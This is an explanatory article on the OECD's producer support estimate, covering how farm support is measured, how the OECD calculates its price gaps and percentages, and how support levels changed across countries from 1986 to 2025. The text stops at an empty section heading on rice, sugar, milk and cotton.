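# OECD producer support estimates and the long decline of farm support

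## What farm support is and what its decline might show

Farm support is the money that government policy moves to farmers from taxpayers and people who buy food. Nearly every rich country provides some. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, publishes yearly estimates of farm support going back to 1986. Its central measure, the producer support estimate (PSE), is the yearly monetary value of transfers from consumers and taxpayers to individual farmers that arise from farm policy. The OECD usually gives the PSE as a percentage of gross farm receipts, which are the value of farm output at domestic farm-gate prices plus the government's payments to farmers. A figure of 20% means that a fifth of farmers' gross receipts came from policy.

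Farmers are a small minority in rich countries, but they still receive a lot of support. American farms produced about 0.8% of US GDP in 2023 (USDA Economic Research Service, *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*) and provide less than 2% of the country's jobs. In the European Union, agriculture contributed an estimated 1.2% of GDP in 2024 (Eurostat, *Performance of the agricultural sector*, 2025) and employed 8.4 million people in 2023, about 4% of all workers (Cyprus Mail, *EU farm workforce shrinks as agriculture share falls sharply*, 2026). Support averaged 17.4% of farm receipts in the EU, more than 40% in Norway and Switzerland, and 52% in Iceland in the OECD's latest figures, for 2023-25 (Ruíz Simón, *Las ayudas a la agricultura subieron casi un 15% en dos años*, 2026).

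OECD (2005) estimates that transfers to farmers made up 37% of farm receipts across the OECD in 1986-88. They now make up a little under 13%. Farmers are a tiny group that still receives large sums, but the share of their receipts that comes from support has fallen by about two thirds within a working lifetime. Which of these facts matters more depends on what the support consists of and what one takes it to be evidence for.

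### How policy moves money to farmers

Most farm support measures raise the price a farmer gets, pay the farmer directly, or lower the farmer's costs. Who ends up paying depends on the type of measure.

Cabbage in Korea is a simple case of price support. Until May 2024, Korea charged a 27% tariff on imported cabbage. An importer who bought a crate abroad for 10,000 won owed another 2,700 at the border and had to recover it from the buyer, so a Korean grower could charge up to roughly 12,700 won before losing the sale to imports. The extra 2,700 won on a Korean crate went from shopper to grower and never appeared in the government's accounts. The OECD's *Developments in agricultural policies and support by country* (2025) describes how the government dropped the tariff to zero after hot weather cut the harvest and wholesale prices climbed. Two months later, the Philippines cut its rice tariff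 from 35% to 15% to hold down inflation. Both governments gave up some protection for growers to help shoppers, a trade-off that price support always involves.

A guaranteed price has much the same effect. The government promises to buy a crop at a set minimum price, so farmers don't have to sell for less. This generally requires a tariff too, because foreign growers would otherwise ship in large amounts of grain to sell at the same price. The OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025) lists tariffs, minimum prices and tariff rate quotas among the most common measures of this type. A tariff rate quota lets in a fixed quantity at a low duty and charges more on the rest. The OECD calls the transfer that results from these measures market price support.

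Market price support can also be negative. If a government bans exports of a crop, the domestic price falls below the world price, and farmers in effect subsidise consumers. Türkiye banned exports of bulk olive oil until the end of May 2024 to keep domestic prices down. India and Argentina hold down farm prices on a far larger scale, and in both countries policy takes more from farmers than it gives them.

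Payments from the budget are easier to see than support through higher market prices. In 2024 Ukraine introduced a payment per hectare for farms in or near the fighting. A farmer with 50 hectares gets 50 times the rate, whatever the price of wheat. Payments per tonne, bale or head of livestock influence what farmers produce. The OECD gives the example of a payment per bale of cotton, which leads farmers to plant cotton where they would have grown something else. A government can also attach conditions to a payment. Switzerland pays a sum per animal to farmers whose barns give livestock room to move freely. It could not do this through a tariff, because farmers who ignored the rules would also get the higher market price.

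Governments sometimes swap one method for the other. In 1993 the EU sharply cut its price supports for grain and beef and paid farmers by the area of their land instead, while Japan kept its tariffs on rice and wheat. Yamashita, in *Obstacles to Trade Liberalization*, argues that the European method gives farmers the same protection at a smaller cost to the nation. Suppose a country eats 100 tonnes of beef, of which it raises 60, and a tariff lifts the price by $1,000 a tonne. Shoppers pay $100,000 more, of which farmers get $60,000 and the treasury collects $40,000 as import duty. If the government abolishes the tariff and pays farmers $60,000 from the budget, farmers are no worse off and shoppers save $100,000, but taxpayers have to cover both the $60,000 and the lost duty. These amounts cancel out, so the nation's gain must come chiefly from people buying more beef once it is cheaper and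 from farmers no longer raising beef that costs more than imports. Poorer households also benefit because they spend a larger share of their income on food. Political opponents can find the payments more easily, because they appear in the budget every year and the cost of the tariff does not.

The remaining method is to lower farmers' costs. Kazakhstan, for instance, subsidises fertiliser, pesticides and machinery, and Italy has spent more on covering the interest on farmers' bank loans. The US government pays part of the cost of insuring crops, so its spending varies with the weather and crop prices. According to the USDA Economic Research Service, federal spending on crop insurance fell in fiscal 2014 because extreme weather had eased and crop prices had dropped. Input subsidies are a poor way of raising farmers' incomes. In OECD modelling from 2001, only 25% of such support became additional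 income for farmers, and much of the rest went to the companies that sell fuel, seed and fertiliser. Since 2024, Kazakhstan has paid the subsidies for some inputs directly to domestic manufacturers.

Price support is the largest of these channels. The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2025* (2025) estimates that policies transferred $624 billion a year to individual farmers in 54 countries in 2022-24, of which $334 billion came through price support and $290 billion from budgets. In Britain and the EU, price support makes up a smaller share, roughly a quarter. That is still large enough that the percentages should not be read as a comparison of subsidy cheques, as FarmingUK's *UK farmers receive less support than EU counterparts, OECD finds* (2026) warned.

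### Economic weight and two readings of the decline

A sector's economic weight is its share of national output and of employment. These shares can differ considerably in farming. In the EU, farming's share of workers is about three times its share of output, which matters politically because workers vote. Where the sector's boundary is drawn matters even more. *More Than Food*, a page from the Arkansas Farm Bureau, a farmers' lobby, counts about 2.5 million direct agricultural jobs in the United States. Adding food manufacturing, wholesaling and retailing raises its count to more than 24 million, or 15% of the workforce, and adding suppliers and the wider spending supported by all these activities raises it to nearly 49 million. The wider figures help a lobby make its case, but they are less useful for judging farm support because they include workers who do not receive it, such as supermarket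 cashiers. Narrower figures also have flaws. The international series on farm employment published by Our World in Data includes hunting, forestry and fishing. Where a country's numbers come from business surveys, the series also leaves out the self-employed, a serious omission in farming.

Farming's economic weight in rich countries has fallen a long way, however the sector is defined, and the history of farm support can be read against that fall in two main ways. The persistence reading is that farmers kept their political influence after losing economic weight, and need not lose it later. The lag reading is that their influence followed their economic weight down, some decades later.

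Both have had defenders in the United States, who disagree partly about where political power comes from. Resources' *Politics and the Farmer* argues that it comes from legislative seats. Farm programmes last only as long as elected representatives consent to them, and as people leave the countryside, farm districts lose delegates in Congress and the state legislatures. *The Agriculture Industry Is Losing Its Voice in American Politics* (2018), from the risk consultancy RANE, applied the same reasoning half a century into the process. Farm employment was falling, the farm vote was falling with it, and growers used to protection risked being sacrificed in the White House's trade disputes. Kyle Kondik, the managing editor of an election newsletter at the University of Virginia, pointed instead to the US Senate in *Despite decline in numbers, farmers and ...* (2015). He argued that because every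 state has two senators however few people live there, agriculture has a bigger say than its numbers alone would give it. This is a good point, but it shows only that rural states keep their votes. Most people in those states do not farm, so it remains uncertain whether their senators will go on voting for farm programmes.

Influence that persists and influence that declines after a lag look identical until the lag ends. Suppose that farming's share of a country's workers falls from 20% to 3% between 1950 and 1990, and that farmers' influence follows exactly the same path forty years later. An observer in 1985 would see that farmers had lost most of their share of the workforce but none of their influence, and would reasonably conclude that influence persists. Their influence would start to fall only in 1990 and would not finish falling until 2030.

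Nobody knows the length of the lag beforehand, which makes both readings hard to refute. If support holds steady for another decade, a believer in the lag can say that the decline has not arrived yet. A believer in persistence can attribute a fall in support to something other than lost influence, such as a trade agreement or a run of high crop prices. Each side can also cite a measure that suits it, because support in money terms is near its record while support as a share of receipts is far below where it started. Progress requires examining why the share fell and whether the timing fits, country by country if possible.

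The question has recently interested people who study artificial intelligence. Some of them argue that humans will lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their part in each, even if no AI ever seizes control. They call this gradual disempowerment. The claim that people will lose power along with their jobs is weaker if a group can keep its power long after its work has stopped mattering much. But the history of farmers offers no reassurance if they lost their power too, only later.

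### Support as evidence of influence

Both readings are about political influence, but the OECD measures support. Influence is the ability to get governments to do things they would not otherwise do. The support a group receives is evidence of its influence, and often good evidence, but the two can fail to match for several reasons.

Support can change without any government decision. Market price support depends on the gap between domestic and world prices, and the OECD cautions that movements in world prices or exchange rates can change that gap even if tariffs stay the same. British support was 18-19% of farm receipts from 2017 to 2021 and about 12-14% from 2022 to 2025. Some of that drop may well be political, as Britain was replacing the EU's farm payments with its own schemes in those years. But the OECD traces part of the fluctuation to price support for livestock products, especially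 beef and poultry, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of any political influence British farmers lost. Bad weather can also raise support. The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2026* (2026) finds that support has grown faster than production since 2023. In the OECD countries, a significant part of the increase is one-off disaster aid, which governments also give to groups with little lobbying power.

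Governments may also support farms for reasons other than pressure from farmers. Norway's farm strategy sets a target of growing half of the country's food, and Japan's basic farm law makes food security a core principle. Voters with no ties to farming can favour both. Farm organisations no doubt encourage such aims, and it is hard to say how much of the resulting money is due to their influence. Makers of fertiliser and machinery capture much of an input subsidy, so its survival may owe as much to manufacturers' lobbying as to farmers'.

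Low farm support does not necessarily mean that farmers have little political influence. New Zealand's economy relies on farming far more than most rich economies do, yet its government scrapped nearly all farm subsidies in the 1980s. Support there was just 1% of farm receipts in 2008-10, the lowest level in the OECD, according to WATTAgNet's *OECD support to agriculture at historic lows*. Weak influence could explain this, but it is at least as likely that farmers who sell most of their output abroad have little use for tariffs at home and would rather see other countries lower theirs.

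Farmers can also use political influence to win benefits that are not transfers. In 2024 the EU relaxed some of the environmental conditions attached to its farm payments, with the stated aim of reducing the burden on farmers. A farmer who receives the same payment but no longer has to meet a condition has gained something of value, but this gain does not raise the producer support estimate.

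## How the producer support estimate is calculated

### Where the measure came from

The producer support estimate began as a tool for trade diplomacy. After the Second World War, rich countries set out to grow more food, and by around 1980 several of them had large surpluses. According to the OECD's manual on its support measures (OECD, 2010), governments stored the excess or subsidised its export, which drove down world prices and took markets from competitive farmers elsewhere. To trade a cut in one country's rice tariff for a cut in another's payments to wheat growers, negotiators needed a common unit for the two. In 1982 ministers from the OECD countries called for a gradual reduction in protection and asked the organisation's staff for a way to measure it.

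OECD staff chose a method that the agricultural economist Tim Josling had developed in 1973 and 1975 for the Food and Agriculture Organization, the UN's food agency. Josling drew on tariff theory, in which any farm policy has a subsidy equivalent, the payment per tonne that would lead farmers to produce as much as they do under the policy. He called the measure the producer subsidy equivalent, or PSE. The OECD's first major study to use it came out in 1987, and the first estimates covered 1979-81 for Australia, Austria, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, the United States and the European Economic Community. Ministers gave the OECD a mandate to produce the estimates in 1987, and it has done so ever since.

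The OECD first defined the PSE as the payment that would compensate farmers for the income they would lose if a policy ended, but calculated it as the money that policy adds to farmers' revenue. Suppose two policies each add $1,000 to a farmer's revenue. If one pays by the tonne, the farmer will spend part of the $1,000 on growing extra tonnes and end up with less income than under the other. One of the first critiques made this point in 1988, and in 1990 the OECD rewrote the definition to cover transfers whatever their effect on income. In 1999 it changed the name to "producer support estimate" and kept the initials. The new name suited payments for things like looking after the landscape, which are hard to describe as subsidies to production.

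The PSE therefore measures government effort, and a dollar of it can add much less than a dollar to farm income. Effort is arguably a more useful measure than income gains for studying political influence, because a government that gives up a dollar for farmers has made the same concession whether they keep all of it or lose half to higher costs.

### Which policies count

A policy counts towards support if farmers are its only or main beneficiaries, regardless of which ministry runs it or what the government says it is for. A tax break open to all small businesses does not count, even if farmers gain a lot from it. A fertiliser subsidy counts, but the OECD includes only the farmers' share because other buyers, such as golf courses, also use fertiliser. A grant for turning barns into holiday flats counts only if the government reserves it for farmers. The OECD leaves out special social security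 terms for farmers because it has not been able to determine whether the benefits are specific to farming.

The estimate includes some support that never appears as government spending. If farmers borrow at 2% when other businesses pay 5%, a farmer with a $100,000 loan receives $3,000 a year in support. The OECD also counts tax concessions, and classifies the lost revenue as budgetary payments.

The estimate is also gross, meaning that the OECD does not deduct what farmers spend to qualify for support. When a Swiss farmer pays to rebuild a barn to qualify for the animal welfare payment, the PSE still includes the whole payment.

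### From the border price to the reference price

The most delicate step is estimating what a farmer would earn per tonne without the policy. The OECD starts from the price at the country's border, which is the import price for products the country mostly imports and the export price for those it mostly exports. Where it cannot observe this price directly, it uses prices in similar or neighbouring countries or, rarely, works from data on tariffs or export taxes.

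A price at the port must be adjusted for quality and transport costs before it can be compared with a price at the farm. Suppose imported wheat arrives at $220 a tonne, but sells for $10 more than local wheat because it is better for milling. The comparable border price is then $210. Trucking the wheat from the port to a flour mill adds $15, so the mill could buy imported wheat of local quality for $225. A local farmer spends $25 to get a tonne to the same mill. Without any policy, the farmer could therefore earn $200 a tonne at the farm gate, which is the reference price.

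Farmers sell sugar beet and live cattle, while traders ship refined sugar and beef, so the OECD adjusts prices for processing costs and changes in weight. Raw milk is rarely traded internationally, so the OECD works out an implicit reference price for it. These adjustments can substantially affect the measured price gap. If the domestic price is $250 and the reference price is $200, a $10 error in the transport cost changes the gap by a fifth.

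The OECD calculates a price gap only where the government has a policy that could cause one, such as a tariff, an export ban or state purchases of grain. Otherwise it assumes the gap is zero. Without this rule, any leftover difference in freight or quality would count as support for farmers, or as a tax on them, in countries that do not intervene in their markets.

### From the price gap to the percentage

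Market price support for a single product is the price gap times the quantity produced, less two deductions:

Market price support = (domestic price − reference price) × quantity − producer levies − excess feed cost

The quantity includes exports because farmers can receive the higher domestic price on them even though foreign buyers do not pay it. Suppose farmers grow 10 million tonnes at a supported price of $250 a tonne. Consumers at home buy 8 million, and the government buys the other 2 million and sells them abroad at $200. Farmers receive an extra $50 a tonne, or $500 million in total. Consumers provide $400 million of this, and taxpayers provide $100 million by covering the loss on exports.

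Producer levies are charges that farmers pay towards the cost of a support scheme, including penalties for exceeding a production quota. Excess feed cost is the extra amount that livestock farmers pay for domestic grain when its price is above the reference price. If pig farmers buy 2 million tonnes at $50 a tonne above the reference price, $100 million passes from them to grain farmers, and farmers as a whole gain nothing. The OECD subtracts this sum from the support for livestock, so support for a meat can be negative even if the meat's price matches the world price.

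The OECD measures price gaps for only some farm products. Its *Producer and Consumer Support Estimates*, a user's guide to the figures for 1986-2003, lists 19 products for Japan, including spinach and Welsh onions, but only seven for Iceland, all from livestock. The OECD assumes that the remaining products receive the same average rate of price support as the measured ones. If the measured products make up 80% of the value of output and receive $400 million in price support, it adds $100 million for the other 20%. The result will be too high if the unmeasured products have less protection, and too low if they have more. To limit the error, the OECD has tried to add products in countries where its list covered less than 70% of output.

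Most budgetary payments appear in government accounts, so they need no such estimate. Adding them to market price support gives the PSE. The table shows the calculation for a country with one crop, no levies and no livestock. Farmers produce 10 million tonnes (*Q*) and sell them at a domestic price of $250 a tonne (*P*), the reference price is $200 a tonne (*R*), and the government pays farmers $300 million (*B*) based on the area they plant.

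| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market price support | (*P* − *R*) × *Q* | $50 × 10 million = $500 million |
| PSE | market price support + *B* | $500 million + $300 million = $800 million |
| Gross farm receipts | *P* × *Q* + *B* | $2,500 million + $300 million = $2,800 million |
| %PSE | 100 × PSE ÷ gross farm receipts | 28.6% |
| Nominal protection coefficient | (*P* + output payments per tonne) ÷ *R* | 250 ÷ 200 = 1.25 |
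| Nominal assistance coefficient | gross farm receipts ÷ (*R* × *Q*) | 2,800 ÷ 2,000 = 1.4 |

The nominal protection coefficient is the amount a farmer receives per tonne, divided by the reference price. In this example the farmer receives 25% more than the reference price, so the coefficient is 1.25. Payments by area do not affect it, but payments by the tonne do. If the government paid the same $300 million at a rate of $30 a tonne, the coefficient would rise to 1.4. Across the 54 countries in the OECD's 2025 report, farmers received prices 4% above world prices on average in 2022-24, down from 13% in 2000-02.

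The nominal assistance coefficient covers all support, however farmers receive it. It follows directly from the percentage. Taking the PSE away from gross farm receipts leaves $2,000 million, which is the value of the crop at the reference price. This is 71.4% of receipts, or 1 − %PSE/100. Receipts must therefore be 1 ÷ 0.714, or 1.4, times what the crop would be worth without support:

Nominal assistance coefficient = 1 ÷ (1 − %PSE/100)

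Unlike the PSE in money, the percentage and the coefficients allow comparison between countries and over long periods. A PSE in dollars grows with inflation and with the size of the farm sector, even if each tonne is supported at the same rate as before. Neither the percentage nor the coefficients measure profit, because gross farm receipts are what farmers take in before paying for feed, fuel, rent and wages.

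### Why the percentage is not linear

Support counts in both the numerator of the %PSE (the PSE) and the denominator (gross farm receipts), so each further increase in support adds less to the percentage. In the OECD's examples, where price support is the only form of support, support is 50% of receipts if the domestic price is double the world price and 80% if it is five times the world price. At a world price of $200, the first $200 of price support adds 50 percentage points, while the next $600 adds only 30. The percentage stays below 100 as long as the crop has some value on the world market.

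Negative support has no such limit. If the domestic price is half the world price, support is −100% of receipts, because farmers lose as much as they receive. At a quarter of the world price, it would be −300%. Halving and doubling are changes of the same size as ratios, but a domestic price twice the world price gives support of only 50%.

High percentages therefore represent more support than they appear to. In 1986, four of every five dollars that rice producers in OECD countries received came from support policies, so their receipts were about five times what the rice would have earned at world prices.

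The same arithmetic affects the measured size of the long decline in farm support. The OECD average of 37% in 1986-88 corresponds to an assistance coefficient of 1.59, and the 13% of 2022-24 to one of 1.15, so policy raised farmers' receipts by 59% at the start and by 15% at the end. Support fell by three quarters on this measure, compared with two thirds when measured by the percentages. A comparison with the fall in farm employment therefore depends on which measure is used. Both measures would also fall if the world price rose while the domestic price stayed the same.

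### What triggers a payment

The OECD sorts budgetary payments by what a farmer has to do to receive them, regardless of the government's stated purpose. Two governments may both want to help small farms, but if one pays by the litre of milk and the other sends every farm the same cheque, the payments will have quite different effects on how much milk farmers produce. The OECD has revised its categories twice as policies changed, and the current set dates from 2007.

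| What the payment depends on | What brings a farmer more money |
|---|---|
| Current output of a product | Producing more of it |
| Use of inputs | Buying more fertiliser or fuel, investing in buildings, or using subsidised advice |
| Current area, animals, receipts or income | Planting more land or keeping more animals, where the payment depends on these |
| Past area, animals, receipts or income, with production required | Nothing, but the farmer must go on producing something |
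| Past area, animals, receipts or income, with production optional | Nothing, and the farmer may stop producing |
| Criteria unrelated to farm products | Retiring land for the long term or providing something like hedgerows; some payments are the same for every farmer |

The last category covers payments that the OECD has too little information to classify. The OECD also records the conditions attached to each payment. In 2022-24, about 23% of support to producers came with requirements on how to farm, and most of these requirements only obliged farmers to follow rules that already applied.

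Based on its economic modelling, the OECD describes three kinds of support as potentially the most distorting to production and trade: market price support, payments based on output, and subsidies for inputs, such as fertiliser, with no limits on their use. All three reward farmers for producing more. Suppose wheat costs $200 a tonne on the world market and a tariff lifts the domestic price to $250. A farmer will then grow an extra tonne that costs $240 to produce, and the country uses $240 worth of land, fuel and labour to get wheat it could have imported for $200. If the government instead pays the farmer a fixed sum based on how much land was planted twenty years ago, the extra tonne sells for only $200 and is not worth growing.

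Fixed payments can still affect production, because a farmer who would otherwise have sold up may use the money to stay in business and keep the land in production. The OECD user's guide makes this point about payments that top up overall farm income. Unlike support tied to output, however, fixed payments do not make each additional tonne more profitable.

The most distorting kinds of support, including input subsidies, tend to add little to farmers' incomes, yet they made up about two thirds of the positive support that producers received in 2022-24. This choice makes more sense if governments want more domestic production as well as higher farm incomes, or if they prefer support that does not appear in the budget.

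### Negative support

The PSE is negative if farmers lose more from policies that hold prices down than they receive from the budget. Suppose the government in the one-crop country restricts exports and the domestic price drops to $150, while the reference price stays at $200. Market price support is now −$500 million. The government still pays farmers $300 million, so the PSE is −$200 million. Gross farm receipts are $1,800 million, which gives a %PSE of −11.1% and an assistance coefficient of 0.9, meaning that receipts are 10% lower than they would be with no farm policy.

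Makhana Mornings' *OECD’s India farm-support estimate looks beyond subsidy spending* (2026) reports that budgetary payments were 10.7% of Indian farm receipts in 2023-25 while net support was −9.2%, so price support must have been close to −20%. The OECD's earlier *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2021* (2021) shows that India raises the prices of some products and lowers those of others. Positive price support was 2% of receipts, negative price support was −17%, and budgetary payments were 8.6%.

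The Indian government lowers farm prices largely to keep food cheap. In 2023 it restricted exports of rice, sugar and onions, which kept more of each crop on the domestic market. Down To Earth's *Indian farmers taxed $120 bn via export restrictions in 2023* puts the cost to farmers at $120 billion. This cost is usually called a tax, although farmers lost the money through lower prices and most of it went to the people who bought the food.

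Only part of the Indian price gap is a deliberate transfer. The OECD's *Agricultural Policies in India* attributes the low farm prices of 2000-2016 partly to trade measures, marketing regulations and minimum support prices that the government set below international prices, and partly to inefficiencies between farmer and buyer that are unrelated to policy. If a trader pays farmers little because storage is poor, the shortfall may still enter the estimate as negative support. The Indian figure, though given to a decimal place, is therefore only an approximate measure of what the government takes from farmers.

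Yearly changes need similar care. India's net support went from −10.6% in 2024 to a provisional −7.1% in 2025. India had lifted its rice export controls after good harvests, and this probably contributed to the change. But, as Makhana Mornings notes, the figure alone cannot show that policy changed.

In Argentina the main cause of negative support is export duties. If soybeans sell abroad for $400 a tonne and the exporter owes a 25% duty, the exporter can pay farmers at most $300. Local oil mills can also buy at $300, since farmers have no better offer. The farmer loses $100 on every tonne, which goes to the treasury if the crop is exported and to the mill if it is not. In this example, support from the duty alone is −33% of the farmer's receipts. According to *Retenciones* (Vazquez, 2026), Argentina had the lowest support of the 56 countries in the OECD's 2026 report, although the figures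 do not yet reflect the government's latest cuts to the duties.

The estimate excludes value added tax, payroll charges and pollution taxes that farmers pay at the same rates as other businesses, because these are part of the general rules of the economy. A lower rate for farmers would count as support, and a higher rate would count as negative support.

### Services, consumers and the total

The PSE covers only what reaches farmers individually. The OECD uses a separate measure, the general services support estimate, for government spending on farming as a whole, such as research, agricultural colleges, food inspection and irrigation canals. If the state vaccinates a farmer's cattle, the cost belongs in the PSE, but the cost of quarantine controls belongs in general services. The cost of running public grain stores also counts as general services, even where the stores exist to keep prices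 up, because that money does not reach farmers.

Before 1999, the PSE included general services, so percentages published before then do not match the current series, which the OECD has recalculated back to 1986.

The consumer support estimate measures the same policies from the buyer's side. "Consumer" means the first buyer of a farm product, such as a dairy or a flour mill, and not necessarily a household. When tariffs raise prices, the estimate is negative because buyers pay more to farmers and, on imports, to the treasury. Government spending that makes food cheaper, such as school lunch subsidies, counts as positive.

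The total support estimate (TSE) brings the three together, but it cannot simply add them up. When a tariff moves $60,000 from consumers to beef farmers, the sum appears as a gain in the PSE and as a loss in the consumer estimate. To avoid counting it twice, the OECD takes only the budgetary part of the consumer estimate:

TSE = PSE + general services + budgetary support to consumers

Adding up what people pay for the support gives the same answer. In the earlier beef example, shoppers paid an extra $100,000. Subtracting the $40,000 in duty leaves $60,000, the amount farmers received.

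Across the 54 countries, positive support averaged $842 billion a year in 2022-24. Of this, $624 billion went to producers, $112 billion to general services, and $105 billion to budgetary support for consumers. Negative price support took $179 billion from farmers, 83% of it in India. Net producer support was therefore $445 billion and the net TSE $663 billion. News reports may use either the positive or the net total, and the difference between them is far larger than most yearly changes.

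The TSE also includes budgetary support to consumers. The United States accounts for 98.6% of this support in OECD countries, nearly all of it food assistance for people on low incomes. This spending may increase demand for farm products, but it is little evidence of farmers' political strength. The American TSE could grow because of a recession as easily as because of a successful farm lobby, so the PSE is the better measure of what governments do for farmers.

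The OECD expresses the TSE as a share of GDP because much of it never enters farm receipts. In 2022-24, total support was 0.89% of GDP across the 54 countries and more than 1.6% in the emerging economies among them. Farming is a larger part of those economies, so the same rate of support places a larger burden on the rest of the economy.

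## Support levels from 1986 to 2025

Support in OECD countries fell from 37% of farm receipts in 1986-88 to 28% in 2000-02, and the OECD puts it at 18% for 2010-12 and 13% for 2022-24. Ruíz Simón, citing the 2026 edition, reports slightly under 13% for 2023-25. The last column of the table gives each share as an increase over receipts without support.

| Years | %PSE, OECD countries | Increase in receipts due to support |
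|---|---|---|
| 1986-88 | 37% | 59% |
| 2000-02 | 28% | 39% |
| 2010-12 | 18% | 22% |
| 2017-19 | 17.6% | 21% |
| 2020-22 | 15.2% | 18% |
| 2022-24 | 13% | 15% |
| 2023-25 | just under 13% | about 15% |

### Two long pauses

The decline was uneven. Support dipped to about 30% of receipts in the mid-1990s but rose again, and by 1999 it was only about two percentage points below its 1986 level. *No change in subsidy level since mid 1990s* (2005), a post on a blog about EU farm policy, put the figure for 2004 at 30%, no lower than a decade earlier. It was reasonable then to think the decline had stalled. Support then fell quickly, to 26% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 21% in 2008 (OECD 2009).

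A second pause followed in the 2010s. OECD's *Overall trends in agricultural support* gives 17.6% for 2017-19, barely less than in 2010-12, and the OECD figure for 2018-20 was slightly higher, at 18.2%. By 2020-22 the average had fallen to 15.2%, although support to producers in OECD countries had hardly changed in dollar terms, going from $240 billion a year in 2018-20 to $234 billion, according to the OECD.

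Most of the fall in support therefore took place between 1999 and 2010, with a smaller drop after 2020. Farm employment shrinks much more gradually, so an explanation based on the declining number of farmers also has to account for why support stood still for years at a time.

The cost to buyers fell even more steeply. In the early 2000s, farm policy cost buyers in OECD countries a net 18.1% of their spending on farm products, measured at farm-gate prices. By 2022-24 it cost them 1.9%. The OECD subtracts food assistance for people on low incomes from these figures, and that assistance has grown since the pandemic, so the burden of price support itself has probably fallen somewhat less than the net cost.

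### Why editions disagree about the 1980s

Published figures for 1986-88 range from 45% down to "more than 35%". The 45% figure dates from the late 1990s, before the OECD removed general services from the PSE. *Agricultural policies in OECD countries*, a paper on the 2002 edition, gives 38%, and the OECD gave 37% in 2005. The 2020, 2021 and 2023 editions give only "more than 35%".

The OECD has also revised its estimates for later years. The 2002 edition put support at 32% of receipts in 2000 and 31% in 2001. The 2020 edition put the average for 2000-02 at around 29%, and the OECD lowered it to around 28% a year later.

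New members are one reason for such changes. The OECD had 30 members in 2002 and now has 38. The newcomers include Chile, where support was only 4% of farm income around 2010, according to Agri-Pulse's *Global farm support drops to lowest level since 1986*. The OECD average is members' total support divided by their total farm receipts. Suppose the existing members have receipts of $1,000 billion, of which 20% is support, and a country joins with receipts of $50 billion, of which 4% is support. Support is then $202 billion out of $1,050 billion, so the average drops to 19.2% without any government changing its policy. Better price data, or the addition of a product that the OECD had not measured before, can also change the estimates for much earlier years.

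A disagreement of two or three points about the 1986-88 level makes little difference to a fall of more than twenty points. Revisions matter much more when comparing neighbouring years from different editions, because the whole change between those years may be no larger than a revision.

### OECD countries and all countries

For most of its history, the OECD's yearly report covered only member countries. The 38th report in the series, *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation*, was the 13th to include emerging economies as well. The wider coverage added two averages to the one for OECD members. One counts only positive support, and the other subtracts negative support from positive support. The 2025 edition, which covered 54 countries, gives all three.

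| Average | 2000-02 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| OECD countries | 28% | 13% (2022-24) |
| All covered countries, positive support only | 20% | 12.6% (2022-24) |
| All covered countries, net of negative support | 18% | 9% (2024) |

The first two averages are now close enough to be easily confused, but they were eight points apart in 2000-02. Comparing the 20% with the OECD's later 13% would give a fall of seven points, less than half the true fall in OECD countries.

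The averages for all countries are also flawed as evidence about farmers in rich countries, since they fell partly because farming grew faster in places with little support. In emerging economies, net support rose from 3.8% of receipts in 2000-02 to 6.7% in 2022-24, while in the OECD it fell from 28% to 13%. Given overall averages of 18% and 9%, these rates imply that the OECD's share of all farm receipts dropped from nearly 60% to a little over a third. If the OECD had kept its earlier share, the overall average would now be above 10%. The OECD average is less affected by this shift, so it is the better one to compare with the shrinking economic importance of farmers in rich countries.

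### The spread between countries

Few OECD members are close to the average. Iceland's farmers get 52% of their receipts from support, so they take in about twice what their output would earn without it. Australia and New Zealand provide almost no support. The 1986-88 column below uses OECD estimates from the late 2000s, and its EU figure covers the 12 countries that were members in 1986-88.

| Country | 1986-88 | 2023-25, unless stated |
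|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 76% | 52% |
| Switzerland | 77% | above 40% |
| Norway | 70% | above 40% |
| Korea | 70% | above 40% |
| Japan | 64% | above 35% |
| European Union | 40% | 17.4% |
| United Kingdom | part of the EU | 13% |
| Canada | 36% | 8.2% (2022-24) |
| United States | 22% | 8% |
| Australia | 7% | 2.7% (2022-24) |
| New Zealand | 10% | 1% (2008-10) |

The figures for Canada and Australia come from *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted*, a news item on the 2025 edition. Support has fallen everywhere the table has figures for both periods, but the order of the countries has hardly changed. The five with the highest support in the 1980s still have the highest today. So whatever reduced support did so in very different political systems, without removing the differences between countries.

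The percentages also understate the fall in the most protective countries. When support made up 77% of Swiss farmers' receipts, those receipts were more than four times what their output would have earned without support. The OECD puts support in Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Korea at between 40% and 49% of receipts in 2022-24, so receipts there were less than twice the unsupported level. These governments still support farmers heavily, but they have removed far more protection than the United States ever had.

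Countries also differed in when their support fell. American support was 22% of receipts in 1986-88 and still nearly 20% in 2000-02. By 2011-13 it had dropped to about 8%, according to Agri-Pulse's *Farm subsidies among OECD nations continue to fall*, and it has stayed near that level since. EU support was close to 30% in 2000-02 and has fallen to 17.4%. Low American support is much of the reason the OECD average is below the EU's.

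Farm support in Canada began to decline earlier. Better Farming's *The long-term trend in American support payments to farmers has shifted* reports that support as a share of farm income halved between 1986 and 2001-02. Annual support also fell, from about $6.14 billion in 1986-88 to about $4.2 billion in 2018, while the value of Canadian farm production more than tripled. Canada still supports milk and poultry farmers through regulated prices, so a low national average can coexist with strong protection for a few kinds of farmer.

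Governments can still help farmers when support is near zero. *More action needed to move away from market-distorting farm support*, from CLMR, a research centre at the University of New South Wales, describes Australia, Chile and New Zealand as limiting themselves to safety nets, disaster relief and research. Of these, the PSE excludes research.

### China's rise

China is the only country in the 2025 edition where support has risen significantly as a share of receipts. It rose from 5% in 2000-02 to 13% in 2022-24, then reached 13.5% in 2023-25, slightly above the OECD average. The gap closed mostly because the OECD average fell by about 15 points over this period, while China's figure rose by eight or nine.

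China supports its farmers mainly through prices. Its market price support roughly doubled in 2012 and is the main reason farm policy now raises costs for consumers in emerging economies. The net cost to consumers in those economies rose from almost nothing twenty years ago to 4.1% of their spending on farm products in 2022-24.

China's rate of support is close to the OECD average, but its farm sector is so large that the total is very high. China's share of positive producer support in the covered countries rose from 7% in 2000-02 to about 44% in 2022-24, or some $275 billion a year. In 2022-24 the EU accounted for 16%, the United States for 6% and Japan for 4%. A rise in the world total can therefore come mostly from Chinese price policy, with little or no gain for farmers in rich democracies.

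### Rice, sugar, milk and cotton

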